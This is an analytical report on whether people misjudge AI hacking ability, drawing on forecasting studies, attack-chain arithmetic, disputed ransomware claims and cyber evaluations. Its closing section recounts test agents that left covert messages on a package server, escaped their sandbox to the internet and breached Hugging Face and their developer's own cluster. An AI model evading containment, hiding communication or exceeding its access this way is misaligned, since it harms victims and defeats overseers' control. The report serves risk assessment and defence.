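A minimum standard protects the hospital only if the people who set it have a fair idea of what attackers can do. A rule that allows a month to install a patch makes sense if attackers need three months to build an exploit, but not if they need ten hours. People who make the second claim think such estimates are usually too low. For instance, Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that AI capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect, so safety measures lag behind.

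People who judge AI badly could overestimate or underestimate it, so the claim needs a reason why they would mostly underestimate it. There are at least five possible reasons, and they don't all apply to the same people.

### Experience with old and free models

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later directed AI at Tesla, argued that two groups were talking past each other about AI. One group had tried the free version of ChatGPT sometime in the previous year and still judged AI by it. The other paid for the newest agents and used them all day for programming, mathematics or research.

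Some of the first group were judging a much older model than they realised. Willison (2026), who quotes Karpathy, points out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a model from the GPT-4o era, with a self-reported knowledge cutoff of April 2024. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, a model two years behind the best can complete tasks only 1/64 as long.

According to Karpathy, paying for the best model would not have closed the gap, because progress had been fastest in areas most people never try. Developers improve models partly by letting them attempt a task many times and rewarding the attempts that succeed. This works best when a computer can check the result, such as whether a program passes its tests. There is no such check for whether a letter is good or advice is sensible. Developers also concentrate on technical work because businesses pay the most for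 it.

Hacking is one of the areas where AI improves quickly, because success is easy to check: an exploit either opens the protected file or it doesn't. Karpathy named finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as one of the things the best agents could already do. A hospital manager who uses AI to draft emails sees an area where it improves more slowly. If the manager does ask a public model to break into something, the developer's safeguards will probably make it refuse, so the manager won't learn whether it could have succeeded.

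However, Karpathy was describing reactions on social media and did not measure anything. The argument also fits the public better than it fits security practitioners, many of whom use coding agents at work. Heavy users, who Karpathy joked were the people most prone to "AI Psychosis", can make the opposite mistake of assuming that a model that is excellent at programming is as good at everything else.

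### Poor intuition for exponential growth

Even people who know the latest models may misjudge how quickly AI will improve. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue an exponentially growing series by intuition. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90 percent of participants estimated less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds estimated less than a tenth.

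The participants expected growth to compound, but far too slowly. If the true series is y = eᵇˣ, where x counts the time steps and b sets the speed of growth, their answers fitted a curve with βb in place of b. According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, β was typically below 0.2, so their answers typically implied less than a fifth of the true exponent.

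In the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so five steps later the series reaches about 22,000. Someone who continues from 148 with β = 0.2 multiplies by only 1.22 at each step and reaches about 400. The same person would expect a hacking ability that doubles every four months to grow by a factor of about 1.5 in a year, when it actually grows by a factor of 8.

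Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, treats the classic experiment as flawed research that scientists cited too readily during the COVID-19 pandemic. The experiment's famous percentages therefore deserve less weight than the general pattern, which later experiments also found. In March 2020, participants in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* had to recall the number of coronavirus cases on each of the past five days. Their average answers formed nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth by 45.7 percent. If people picture AI progress this way, they could overrate it early on and underrate it later, so past exaggerated warnings would not show that current ones are exaggerated too.

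The bias also seems to matter outside the laboratory. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, found that households with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less, even after allowing for many other differences between them.

Forecasters, though, usually look at a chart and rarely guess the next number in a series. The chart usually has a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling takes up the same height, so steady exponential growth becomes a straight line. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) tested 521 people and found that they extrapolated linear trends precisely and largely without bias.

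Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, tested whether a chart's scale helps people predict such growth. They showed 122 volunteers charts of the first 20 days of an imaginary epidemic and asked for the number of cases on day 30. The correct answers ranged from 2,000 to 10,000. Each epidemic appeared on both a linear and a logarithmic scale, with the vertical axis ending at either 1,000 or 10,000 cases.

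With a logarithmic scale, the volunteers were close to the right answer for the slowest epidemic, which grew by an average of 31 percent a day. For the three fastest, they mostly did no better than with a linear chart whose axis fitted the data. They did worst with a linear chart whose axis ran far above the data, because the early growth then looked flat. A chart that compares AI hackers with the best human teams could mislead in the same way if the human level is so high that several doublings near the bottom hardly show.

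An expert with a good chart and a calculator should therefore escape most of this bias, but two difficulties remain. A logarithmic chart makes it easy to extend the line but hard to grasp what the next point means, because the step from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks looks no bigger than the step from one minute to eight. The expert also has to decide whether the trend will continue. A forecaster who expects progress to slow down may be wrong, as some were when AI hacking outran earlier projections, but poor intuition about curves doesn't cause that error.

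People also don't notice the problem in themselves. Participants in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* strongly overestimated the accuracy of their answers, and the paper argues that a calculator fixes the arithmetic but not a misunderstanding of how growth works. More data doesn't help much either, according to the study of longer series. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports that people made much smaller errors when the series was inverted so that it fell. A security team might therefore judge the trend better from the time or money an attack takes, which falls, than from the length of task a model can complete, which rises.

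### The usual run and the best run

Suppose a model attempts the same simulated break-in five times and completes 6, 8, 9, 11 and 32 of its 32 steps. The average, about 13 steps or 41 percent of the attack, makes the model seem unable to break in, even though it succeeded once. The average is the right measure for a company that wants an AI system to process invoices, but an attacker who can start again after a failure cares about the successful run.

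People who use AI for ordinary work ask once, see a mistake and conclude that the model is unreliable. They are right, but that unreliability matters little if an attacker can discard the failed attempts. Attackers can also use far more tokens on each attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a cyber range called The Last Ones, where a model has to complete 32 steps to steal data from a company's internal database. The evaluation used five independent runs and allowed up to 100 million tokens, while a typical chatbot question uses perhaps a few thousand.

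How much repetition helps depends on why a model fails. A model with a 20 percent chance of getting into any network will get into about 89 percent of networks if it makes ten independent attempts on each. A model that always gets into two networks in ten and never gets into the other eight will still get into only 20 percent after ten attempts. Both models score 20 percent on a test that allows one attempt per network.

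*RangeFactory* (2026) reports a test of this kind, with one run for each model in each setting. The Chinese model Kimi K3 reached the final target in 15.4 percent of runs when it received the least information about the task. Five attempts per network would raise that to 57 percent if the attempts were independent, but would leave it unchanged if the model always succeeded on the same networks. The true figure is probably in between. If the model keeps failing on one network, an attacker who will accept any victim can move on to another, but that doesn't help an attacker who wants a particular laboratory's model weights.

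Repeated attempts also carry a risk, because failures can give the attacker away. It is unclear how many security practitioners make this mistake. The idea that an attacker needs to succeed only once is among the oldest in their field, and they may apply it to AI without being reminded. On the hardest British range, at least, the distinction between succeeding once and succeeding usually no longer mattered by December 2026, because GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in its typical run.

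### The arithmetic of long attacks

The 32 steps of The Last Ones also show how steady progress can look like a sudden jump. If a model completes each step with probability p, independently of the others, and one failure ends the attack, the whole attack succeeds with probability p³². Raising the per-step success rate from 90 to 99 percent therefore raises the chance of a successful attack from about 3 percent to about 72 percent.

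| Reliability per step | Average steps completed before a failure | Whole attack succeeds | Whole attack succeeds with one retry at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 90% | 9 | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 15 | 19% | 92% |
| 99% | 27 | 72% | 99.7% |

Suppose a model fails at 10 percent of the steps in an attack, and this failure rate halves every four months. The first model succeeds in 3 percent of attacks, and its successors succeed in 19, 44 and 67 percent over the following year. The failure rate per step falls at the same pace throughout, but somebody who tests the first model and comes back a year later will think that something dramatic has happened.

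The calculation is more favourable to defenders than it first appears. If better monitoring lowers an attacker's reliability from 99 to 95 percent at each step, the whole attack's chance of success falls from 72 to 19 percent. An attack is itself a chain of steps, and the proverb about the weakest link often describes the attack better than the hospital's defences.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes much this approach to ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files for money. It divides an attack into stages and describes what happens if each one fails. For example, the attack fails if the malicious code never runs, and the criminals can no longer direct their software inside the network if they lose contact with it.

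Real attackers can often retry a failed step, though, and the last column of the table shows the effect. With a single retry at each step, a model that is 90 percent reliable does as well as a 99 percent reliable model without one. Progress can still look sudden, but the jump comes at a lower level of reliability, so anyone who leaves out retries will expect it too late. Retrying doesn't help if the first failure locks the account or alerts the monitoring team.

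The steps may not be independent either. Suppose a model never fails on half of all networks and is 80 percent reliable per step on the other half. Its average reliability is 90 percent, which gives a success rate of 3 percent under the formula. But it actually succeeds about half the time, because its failures are concentrated in the same networks. Such a model may improve without any jump in its success rate, as the number of networks on which it never fails slowly grows.

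A single hard step has the opposite effect. If a model is 99.9 percent reliable at each of 31 steps and 5 percent reliable at the last one, its average reliability is 97 percent. The formula then predicts that about 37 percent of attacks will succeed, while the true figure is 5 percent. Here the jump would be real and would come when the model learned the hard step.

The RangeFactory results suggest that success clusters. Each attack requires a model to break into three machines in order. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna completed 32.9 percent of the chain on average. If the three break-ins were equally hard and independent, a model with that average would finish about 16 percent of the attacks, but GPT-5.6-Luna finished 23.5 percent. Either some networks were easier than others at every step, or the first machine was the hardest. In both cases, multiplying an average success rate across the three steps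 would have underestimated the model.

The jump looks sudden only to people who count finished attacks. Anyone who tracks partial progress gets plenty of warning, because the average number of steps in the table rises from 9 to 15 to 27 as reliability improves. Testers who use The Last Ones do track it, scoring progress through nine milestones. The arithmetic therefore better explains why a newspaper reader might underestimate AI attackers than why an evaluator might.

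### Attacks that nobody reports

Criminals with a good AI system do not publish their methods, and their victims may never learn how they got in or whether AI helped. Security teams therefore hear about attacks that failed, or that somebody noticed, more often than about those that worked. Some criminals do seek attention, such as extortionists who threaten to publish stolen records, but they publicize the theft without revealing how they did it.

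Much of the remaining information comes from companies that sell AI or protection against it. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) notes that critics see hypocrisy or fear-based marketing when a company spends hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up AI and also warns that AI could be catastrophic. But the company's staff work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and they see early training results for future models months ahead. The people with the most recent knowledge therefore also have the clearest motive to exaggerate.

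Discounting their warnings is reasonable up to a point. A seller's warning is weak evidence if the seller would have issued it whether or not it was true, but that doesn't show that AI attackers are harmless. One way to avoid relying on sellers is to use tests by a government institute that has nothing to sell, which have become much easier to find since these arguments began.

A lack of reported attacks is harder to interpret. Suppose a hospital believes that AI-run break-ins were equally likely to have hit ten hospitals last year or none, and that each break-in had a 10 percent chance of becoming public. If there were ten, the chance that none became public is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent. If the hospital has heard of none, it should lower its estimate of the chance that the ten break-ins happened from 50 to 26 percent. If each break-in instead had a 50 percent chance of becoming public, it should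 lower the estimate to about 0.1 percent.

Because attacks may be kept secret, a year without reports should reassure the hospital only so much. But secrecy alone can't justify raising the hospital's original estimate, and people who cite the absence of reports as evidence that AI attackers are stealthy are claiming too much. This is the weakest of the five explanations, since a year would look quiet whether there were many hidden attacks or none.

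### What Anthropic's survey found

If outdated experience were the main problem, people outside the AI industry would rate today's models lower than insiders do. If they mostly misjudged growth, the two groups would agree about today's models but disagree about future ones. Two surveys from August 2026 allow a rough comparison. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) put mostly the same questions to US adults and to staff at Anthropic, where people build and use the newest models every day.

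Respondents said when they thought AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the results, reports that the 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff had similar views of what AI could already do but very different expectations for the future. Among US adults, 39 percent thought AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91 percent of staff. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, while 5 percent of US workers expected this of their own jobs.

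This fits misjudged growth better than it fits Karpathy's argument. But the analysis left out people who answered "don't know", 12 to 21 percent of the US sample depending on the question. They may well have had the least experience of AI, and so been the people Karpathy had in mind. The staff survey did not offer that answer, though staff could skip a question. The US sample also came from an online panel, which misses adults who do not use the internet.

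The two groups differed about the present in one respect, how much AI helped them. Of the US adults who used AI at work, 26 percent said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59 percent of Anthropic staff. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August AI agents were working six hours there for every hour an employee worked. The public may accept that AI can write a program without having watched it do so all day, and this difference in experience could explain part of the difference in expectations. Karpathy may then be right that experience changes people's views of AI but wrong about which views, since it would affect what they expect of future models more than how they rate current ones.

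The surveys also don't establish that the public is wrong. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2030, and people who expect fast progress are more likely to take a job at an AI company. Staff may also know things the public doesn't because they have seen unreleased models, so the public's lower expectations could be a sensible reading of incomplete information rather than a bias. Public opinion can also change quickly. When the pollsters repeated the US survey in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39 to 44 percent. Earlier that month, an Anthropic researcher had resigned and publicly warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, but it is unclear whether this caused the rise.

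The surveys were about work and the economy, so they provide little evidence about attackers, and the US sample represented the general public rather than security practitioners. The evidence about practitioners is looser, but it points the same way. Axios' *Cybersecurity's dual AI reality* reported from two large security conferences in August 2025 that executives and researchers disagreed mainly about how far AI tools would advance over the following year. Those who were less worried thought criminals lacked the money and computing power to build AI-powered tools. Michael Sikorski of the security company Palo Alto Networks pointed out that attackers would need enough resources to pay the cloud bills for a series of AI agents. Sixteen months later, GPT-6.2 Astra's cheap break-ins on Britain's hardest cyber range had weakened that argument.

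## The case that people overestimate AI attackers

Sceptics also point out that much of the information about AI attacks comes from companies with something to sell, and that some of the most alarming claims have been discredited, including one that carried the name of MIT Sloan, the business school of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

### The paper that blamed AI for 80 percent of ransomware

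*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) claimed that AI drove 80 percent of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Two of the four authors worked at MIT Sloan and two at Safe Security, a security company. The trade press repeated the figure. In September 2025, Sivesind wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had powered more than 2,272 attacks.

The researchers counted every attack by any group they considered "AI-enabled", whatever part AI played. By this method, if one member of a gang used a chatbot to translate a ransom note, all the gang's attacks that year would count.

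A bigger problem is that the 80.83 percent figure is based on only ten ransomware groups, as the paper's own tables show. It comes from dividing 2,272 attacks by 2,811 "recorded ransomware events". The 2,272 attacks are the 2024 totals for eight groups, from LockBit with 815 to FunkSec with 74, and 2,811 is exactly the 2024 total for those eight plus Play and Medusa. A later table lists all ten groups as "AI-associated", which would make the figure 100 percent.

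The paper offered little evidence that these groups used AI at all. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, pointed out that it cited advisories from the US government's cybersecurity agency, none of which mention AI. The paper also gave WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread in 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of the groups, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. MIT had taken the paper offline by 31 October. Michael Siegel, a co-author, replied that its main points were that criminals were using AI more and that someone should find a way to measure this.

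In another false alarm in 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware in circulation, which it named PromptLock. University researchers had built it as a prototype, according to Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project*.

These episodes are good reasons to ask how an estimate was made, but a bad estimate of 80 percent is not evidence that the true figure is close to zero. Beaumont went too far in the other direction by writing that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described an attack it called JADEPUFFER, in which an AI agent ran the ransomware operation itself. When a login failed, the agent worked out why and had an alternative working 31 seconds later, according to SoftwareSeni's *AI-powered cybersecurity and the offence-defence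 arms race*. *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) reported in the same month that some extortionists were using AI to gain leverage in ransom negotiations. Siegel's fallback claim that criminals were using AI more has therefore held up much better than the headline figure.

### Why a test score is not a measure of risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) make a more careful sceptical argument, which does not depend on anyone's motives. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, they object to treating a model's success on hacking tests as direct evidence of danger. A risk assessment normally identifies a hazard, then estimates its frequency, then estimates the damage. A hacking test covers only the first step and part of the second, because it measures how well a model does a task but not whether criminals will use the model for it.

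Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who worked at the technology company Cisco, propose asking about the attackers as well. Criminals are more likely to adopt an AI tool if it cuts their costs, lets them attack many more victims at once, requires little expertise or helps them get past defences. The damage then depends on who adopts the tool, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible and whether it enables attacks by people who previously lacked the skill.

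They illustrate this with fraudulent emails. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though ChatGPT had been released in November 2022 and language models write such emails cheaply and fluently. An industry group that tracks phishing saw a sudden drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web domains. If losing free domains reduced phishing that much, the difficulty of writing emails was probably not what had been holding criminals back.

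Lukošiūtė and Swanda then applied their framework to criminals who ask a chatbot for help. They wrote 100 technical questions that an attacker might plausibly ask, such as how to search part of a Linux system for secret keys. Three leading models were each willing to answer at least 90 percent of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 55 percent correctly, GPT-4 52 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro 33 percent. The researchers rated the risk as only moderate. The answers would save time for people who already knew how to attack, but would not enable a complete novice to carry out an attack or let anyone attack vastly more victims.

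The researchers also said what would worry them more, such as a freely available tool that automated the stages of a ransomware attack after the break-in. JADEPUFFER showed that an agent could do this work, although one case does not show that such tools are widely available. Criminals are also using AI more. In 2025, the security company Forescout found that experienced members of criminal forums doubted AI's usefulness for complex tasks. A year later, it found experienced members teaching newcomers to use AI, and criminals swapping methods for getting around the safeguards on commercial models.

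Adam Swanda went on to help fill the gap that the 2025 paper had identified. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which he wrote with a large group of other researchers, estimates the expected harm from a type of attack in a year from four quantities:

expected harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 50 gangs each attack 20 hospitals a year, 5 percent of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $200,000. The expected harm is $10 million a year. A new model that could raise the success rate from 5 to 7.5 percent would raise the harm to $15 million if all the gangs used it, but would leave it unchanged if none did. If AI raised the number of gangs, the attacks per gang, the success rate, and the cost of each success by half, the harm would rise to about $51 million. A test that measured only the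 success rate would overstate the risk if no gang used the model and badly understate it if AI raised all four quantities.

The researchers modelled nine types of attack and estimated that the AI systems of 2025 increased the risk from seven. Nine human experts provided estimates for one type, and language models simulating experts provided them for all nine. The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success, which suggests that the quantities hacking tests don't measure are also the hardest to estimate. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact figures.

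Lukošiūtė and Swanda's point that a test score is not itself a risk still holds. Their advice to assess the risk before building a test is harder to follow. They acknowledge the objection that broad testing is useful as an early warning because nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous, but they answer that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. The objection looks stronger after the events of 2026. Anyone who had stopped testing autonomous hacking because criminals seemed unlikely to adopt it would have missed much of the progress towards models that can break into a company network on their own.

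### Ordinary weaknesses

Caruana (September 2026) complained in *Stop saying AI hacked the system* about how people described several real break-ins by AI agents. One agent had got into a gym's computer system to move someone up the queue for a morning class. Others had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and reached non-public information at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Caruana argued that the agents had climbed in through an unlocked side window rather than smashing any locks, and that the owners were responsible for leaving it open.

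The missing check behind the misuse of Meta's support agent fits this description. JADEPUFFER also got in through a known flaw in a program called Langflow. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Beaumont as writing that firms that investigate break-ins still traced them to "the classics", such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices.

If ordinary weaknesses are enough to get in, these cases support weakest-link reasoning, but they are poor evidence of whether AI has extraordinary skill. A burglar who can pick any lock will still use an open window, so investigators can learn about a target's weaknesses from the route an attacker took, but very little about the attacker's skill. Tests without an obvious way in are better evidence of the upper limit of that skill, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved a British cyber range in which nobody had deliberately planted an obvious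 way in.

Caruana's window also covers two different situations. The Langflow flaw was public, so an attacker only had to look it up and find a machine that still had it. But Caruana writes that in the gym, Hugging Face and Medicare cases, the agents found undiscovered vulnerabilities and worked out how to exploit them. Another attacker could have used the same flaws only after finding them, and finding flaws is a large part of a hacker's skill.

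The argument's practical advice has held up better than its judgment of AI attackers' skill. If the hospital installs patches promptly and requires a second proof of identity at login, it closes many of the routes that both human and AI attackers use. Caruana thinks these measures have become more urgent for small organisations, now that automation makes them worth attacking.

### The 2025 test of unreliable hackers

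Sceptics gained some experimental support in July 2025. Harme (2025), in *AI-driven cyberattacks remain rare as models show key flaws*, reported on a study in which Forescout tested 50 commercial, open-source and underground models to see whether an inexperienced attacker could rely on them to find and exploit flaws.

In the first two of the four tasks, the model had to find a flaw in a short piece of code. One was a server that stored a user's input without checking its length, and the other was a program that could crash by trying to use an invalid memory address. In the last two, the model had to write working exploits for small vulnerable programs from a public hacking game. The models' answers often changed when the researchers repeated a question. No model completed every stage, and only three commercial models produced a working exploit, with a researcher guiding them by hand.

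Forescout repeated the tasks in 2026 with eight newer models, this time running them as agents that could use tools and test their own work:

| Task | Failed in 2025 (50 models) | Failed in 2026 (8 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Find the missing length check | 48% | None |
| Find the memory-address flaw | 55% | None |
| Write a simple exploit | 66% | 4 of 8 |
| Write a harder exploit | 93% | 6 of 8, including 3 that never reached it |

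Forescout chose strong models for the second test and left out the underground ones, so the two columns are not a fair comparison of the average model. One of the 2026 failures was OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which refused to write either exploit. The clearest sign of progress is that the best models in 2025 needed a researcher to lead them to an exploit, while in 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight Kimi K2.5 wrote both exploits from a simple request.

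The newer models were still unreliable on real software. Forescout gave each of them five attempts to find a serious flaw in an old version of OpenNDS, a program that runs the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks. Only five of the 40 attempts succeeded. In seven others, the model found no serious flaw, and in the remaining 28 it reported one that did not exist or that nobody could exploit. Kimi K2.5, which had written both exploits, was wrong all five times.

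But an attacker can use a second program to weed out the mistakes. Forescout ran an automated system on the latest version of OpenNDS, and it produced 72 warnings, then rejected 66 of them. Another AI agent tested the remaining six on a working copy of the program and rejected four, which left two real, previously unknown flaws. The sceptics were right that a single answer from a model is often wrong. That matters less when answers are easy to check, as they are on an attacker's own copy of a program. But on the hospital's live network, someone could notice each wrong guess.

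### Whether models can find anything new

Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender argued in The Hacker News in April 2026 that language models are badly suited to hacking because they predict the most likely next word, while a hacker looks for the unlikely flaw that everyone else has missed. He compared a model to a navigation app that always suggests the usual road and never the gap in a fence that would save ten minutes.

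The comparison leaves out that a model's predictions depend on what it has read. After it reads a program with an unusual flaw, an accurate description of that flaw may be the most likely continuation. A model can also succeed with ideas it rarely produces, because it can make hundreds of attempts and test each one on a copy of the program.

AI systems had already found many zero-days. Claude Opus 4.6 found flaws in OpenNDS, including one that Forescout's researchers had missed when they examined the program by hand. Mythos helped Mozilla fix 271 flaws in Firefox, a browser that specialists had spent years trying to break. Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that it had found no type of flaw that people could find and Mythos could not.

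Mozilla also wrote that an elite human researcher could have found every one of them. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the file-transfer program curl, similarly concluded in May 2026 that AI tools found new examples of familiar mistakes. Mythos had found one minor vulnerability in curl, and Stenberg considered the excitement about the model mostly marketing. OffSeq's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* gives another explanation for the single finding, which is that curl was already so secure that little was left to find. PentesterLab (2026) also describes a July test in which an AI agent spent almost 12 hours on a program called phpIPAM without finding a flaw that a human researcher knew was there.

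The claim that models cannot find unknown flaws is therefore wrong. The narrower claim, that they find familiar kinds of flaw, fits what Mozilla and Stenberg saw in the spring of 2026, but it is little reassurance to defenders. An attacker who wants the hospital's records needs only one flaw that the hospital has not fixed, and a missing length check works as well as a new kind of flaw.

Some of Zugec's other arguments did not depend on originality. One was that ransomware gangs need reliable software, because victims stop paying if the gang cannot restore their files. If an AI system garbled the encryption keys even 5 percent of the time, the business would fail. This is a good reason to doubt that malware like PromptLock, which consults a model while it runs, would work for gangs. The argument is weaker against malware that a model writes in advance, because the gang can test the program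 before using it, and Zugec accepted that people working with AI can produce mostly reliable code.

Another argument was that AI agents make too much noise. An agent that tries a thousand ways in may set off an alarm that a patient human would avoid. GPT-6.2 Astra's success does not refute this, because no security team was watching the simulated network. Zugec conceded that noise matters only if someone is monitoring for it, and that investigators often find that a victim's systems had recorded clear signs of a break-in that nobody checked. Bitdefender sells the kind of monitoring he recommends, so sceptics can have a commercial interest too. Zugec still expected AI attackers to run cheap, mediocre attacks on thousands of small organisations with identical, poorly protected systems.

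## How forecasts of AI hacking ability compared with results

Nobody can score a prediction like Zugec's because it lacks a number and a date. Other predictions about AI and hacking were more precise, and enough of their dates have passed to compare them with what happened.

### The AI Digest survey

Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast AI progress over the coming year in a survey by the AI Digest. One question was about Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks from professional hacking competitions. AI systems could then solve 35 percent of the tasks. The median forecaster expected them to solve 62 percent by the end of the year, but Epoch AI reports that the best score reached 82 percent.

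Forecasters were further off on Cybench than on any of the survey's other four benchmarks. They were almost exactly right about RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Their forecasts were 13 points too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and 7 points too high on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of programming problems.

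Epoch AI read the forecasters' few dozen written explanations and suggested two reasons why the Cybench forecasts were too low. Some forecasters had only remarked that the tasks looked hard, without extending the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to keep quiet about high hacking scores, which might bring unwelcome scrutiny. Those who lowered their forecasts for that reason misjudged what companies would report, so part of the 20-point gap may have nothing to do with hacking ability.

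The forecasters were also an unusual group. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Even they underestimated AI's hacking ability. But nearly three-quarters had worked or studied in AI, so the survey is weak evidence of what security practitioners expected.

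### A doubling time that kept shrinking

In November 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of hacking task that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies the length by 2.8 and the faster one by 5.9. Then came Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which went well beyond both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

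AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. By a rough calculation, six months of growth would have raised the task length to 27 minutes at the slower rate and 39 minutes at the faster one. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded on every attempt at all six of AISI's tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best AI hacker at the time, and six tasks are very few, but these doubts are small compared with the difference between 39 minutes and eight hours.

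AISI cannot tell how far beyond the trend the new models went, because its longest task takes an expert 12 hours. It also doesn't know whether the jump was a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

The institute fitted its curve to past results, did not offer it as a prediction, and warned that it was not a fixed law. Still, a planner who extended the November estimate would have underestimated AI hacking ability, as would one who switched to the February estimate as soon as it appeared. The revision seems sound, because leaving out any single model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

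Forecasts also depend on how far back the forecaster looks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a separate study by Lyptus Research, which tested models against ten security professionals. Lyptus found that capabilities had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 but every 5.7 months since 2024. Including the earlier years would have made a forecast worse because the pace had increased, although more history normally makes a forecast safer.

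### What the NCSC called unlikely

In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which forecast attacks rather than test scores. It predicted that AI would mainly help attackers write deceptive messages, study their targets and sort through stolen data. The NCSC expected that building exploits and moving through a network would still depend on human expertise in the near term, and that more advanced uses of AI were unlikely before 2025. It assumed that no major breakthrough would occur and advised reviewing that assumption regularly.

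Sixteen months later, in May 2025, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" to be "unlikely to 2027" and said that skilled attackers would need to remain "in the loop". On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25 to 35 percent. The report qualified this forecast by warning that "Technical surprise is likely."

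### The Hugging Face break-in

On 16 July 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face announced that an intruder had spent a weekend in its internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the entire intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) points out that earlier attackers had used AI for single jobs such as writing code or phishing emails. Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were, but five days later OpenAI admitted that they were its own.

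OpenAI had been testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must exploit that flaw to retrieve a flag. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, though they could install software through an internal package server. As usual in such tests, OpenAI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. An unreleased research model did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

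The trouble had started two months earlier, during training. On 12 May an agent that could not get a file it needed left a note on the package server, asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. By 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet, and around that time an OpenAI team saw signs of both the messages and the internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the server as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents' activity disabled the server on 4 July. OpenAI's repair also erased the messages, and the company resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

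By the next day, agents had found a new way to leave messages and another way onto the internet. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed publicly, and shared them with the other agents. From 11 to 13 July agents used these credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on its production servers. According to OpenAI's technical report, 41 server processes were affected and the agents downloaded four private code repositories. They gained the equivalent of an administrator's control over one group of connected machines.

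Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a monitoring system that uses language models to sort through security alerts. It then tried commercial models to help reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work. The company switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. It found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

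Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network. On 19 July they gained administrator access to a research cluster, and an alert that day finally led the company to start shutting down the tests. On 20 July, OpenAI linked the agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face.

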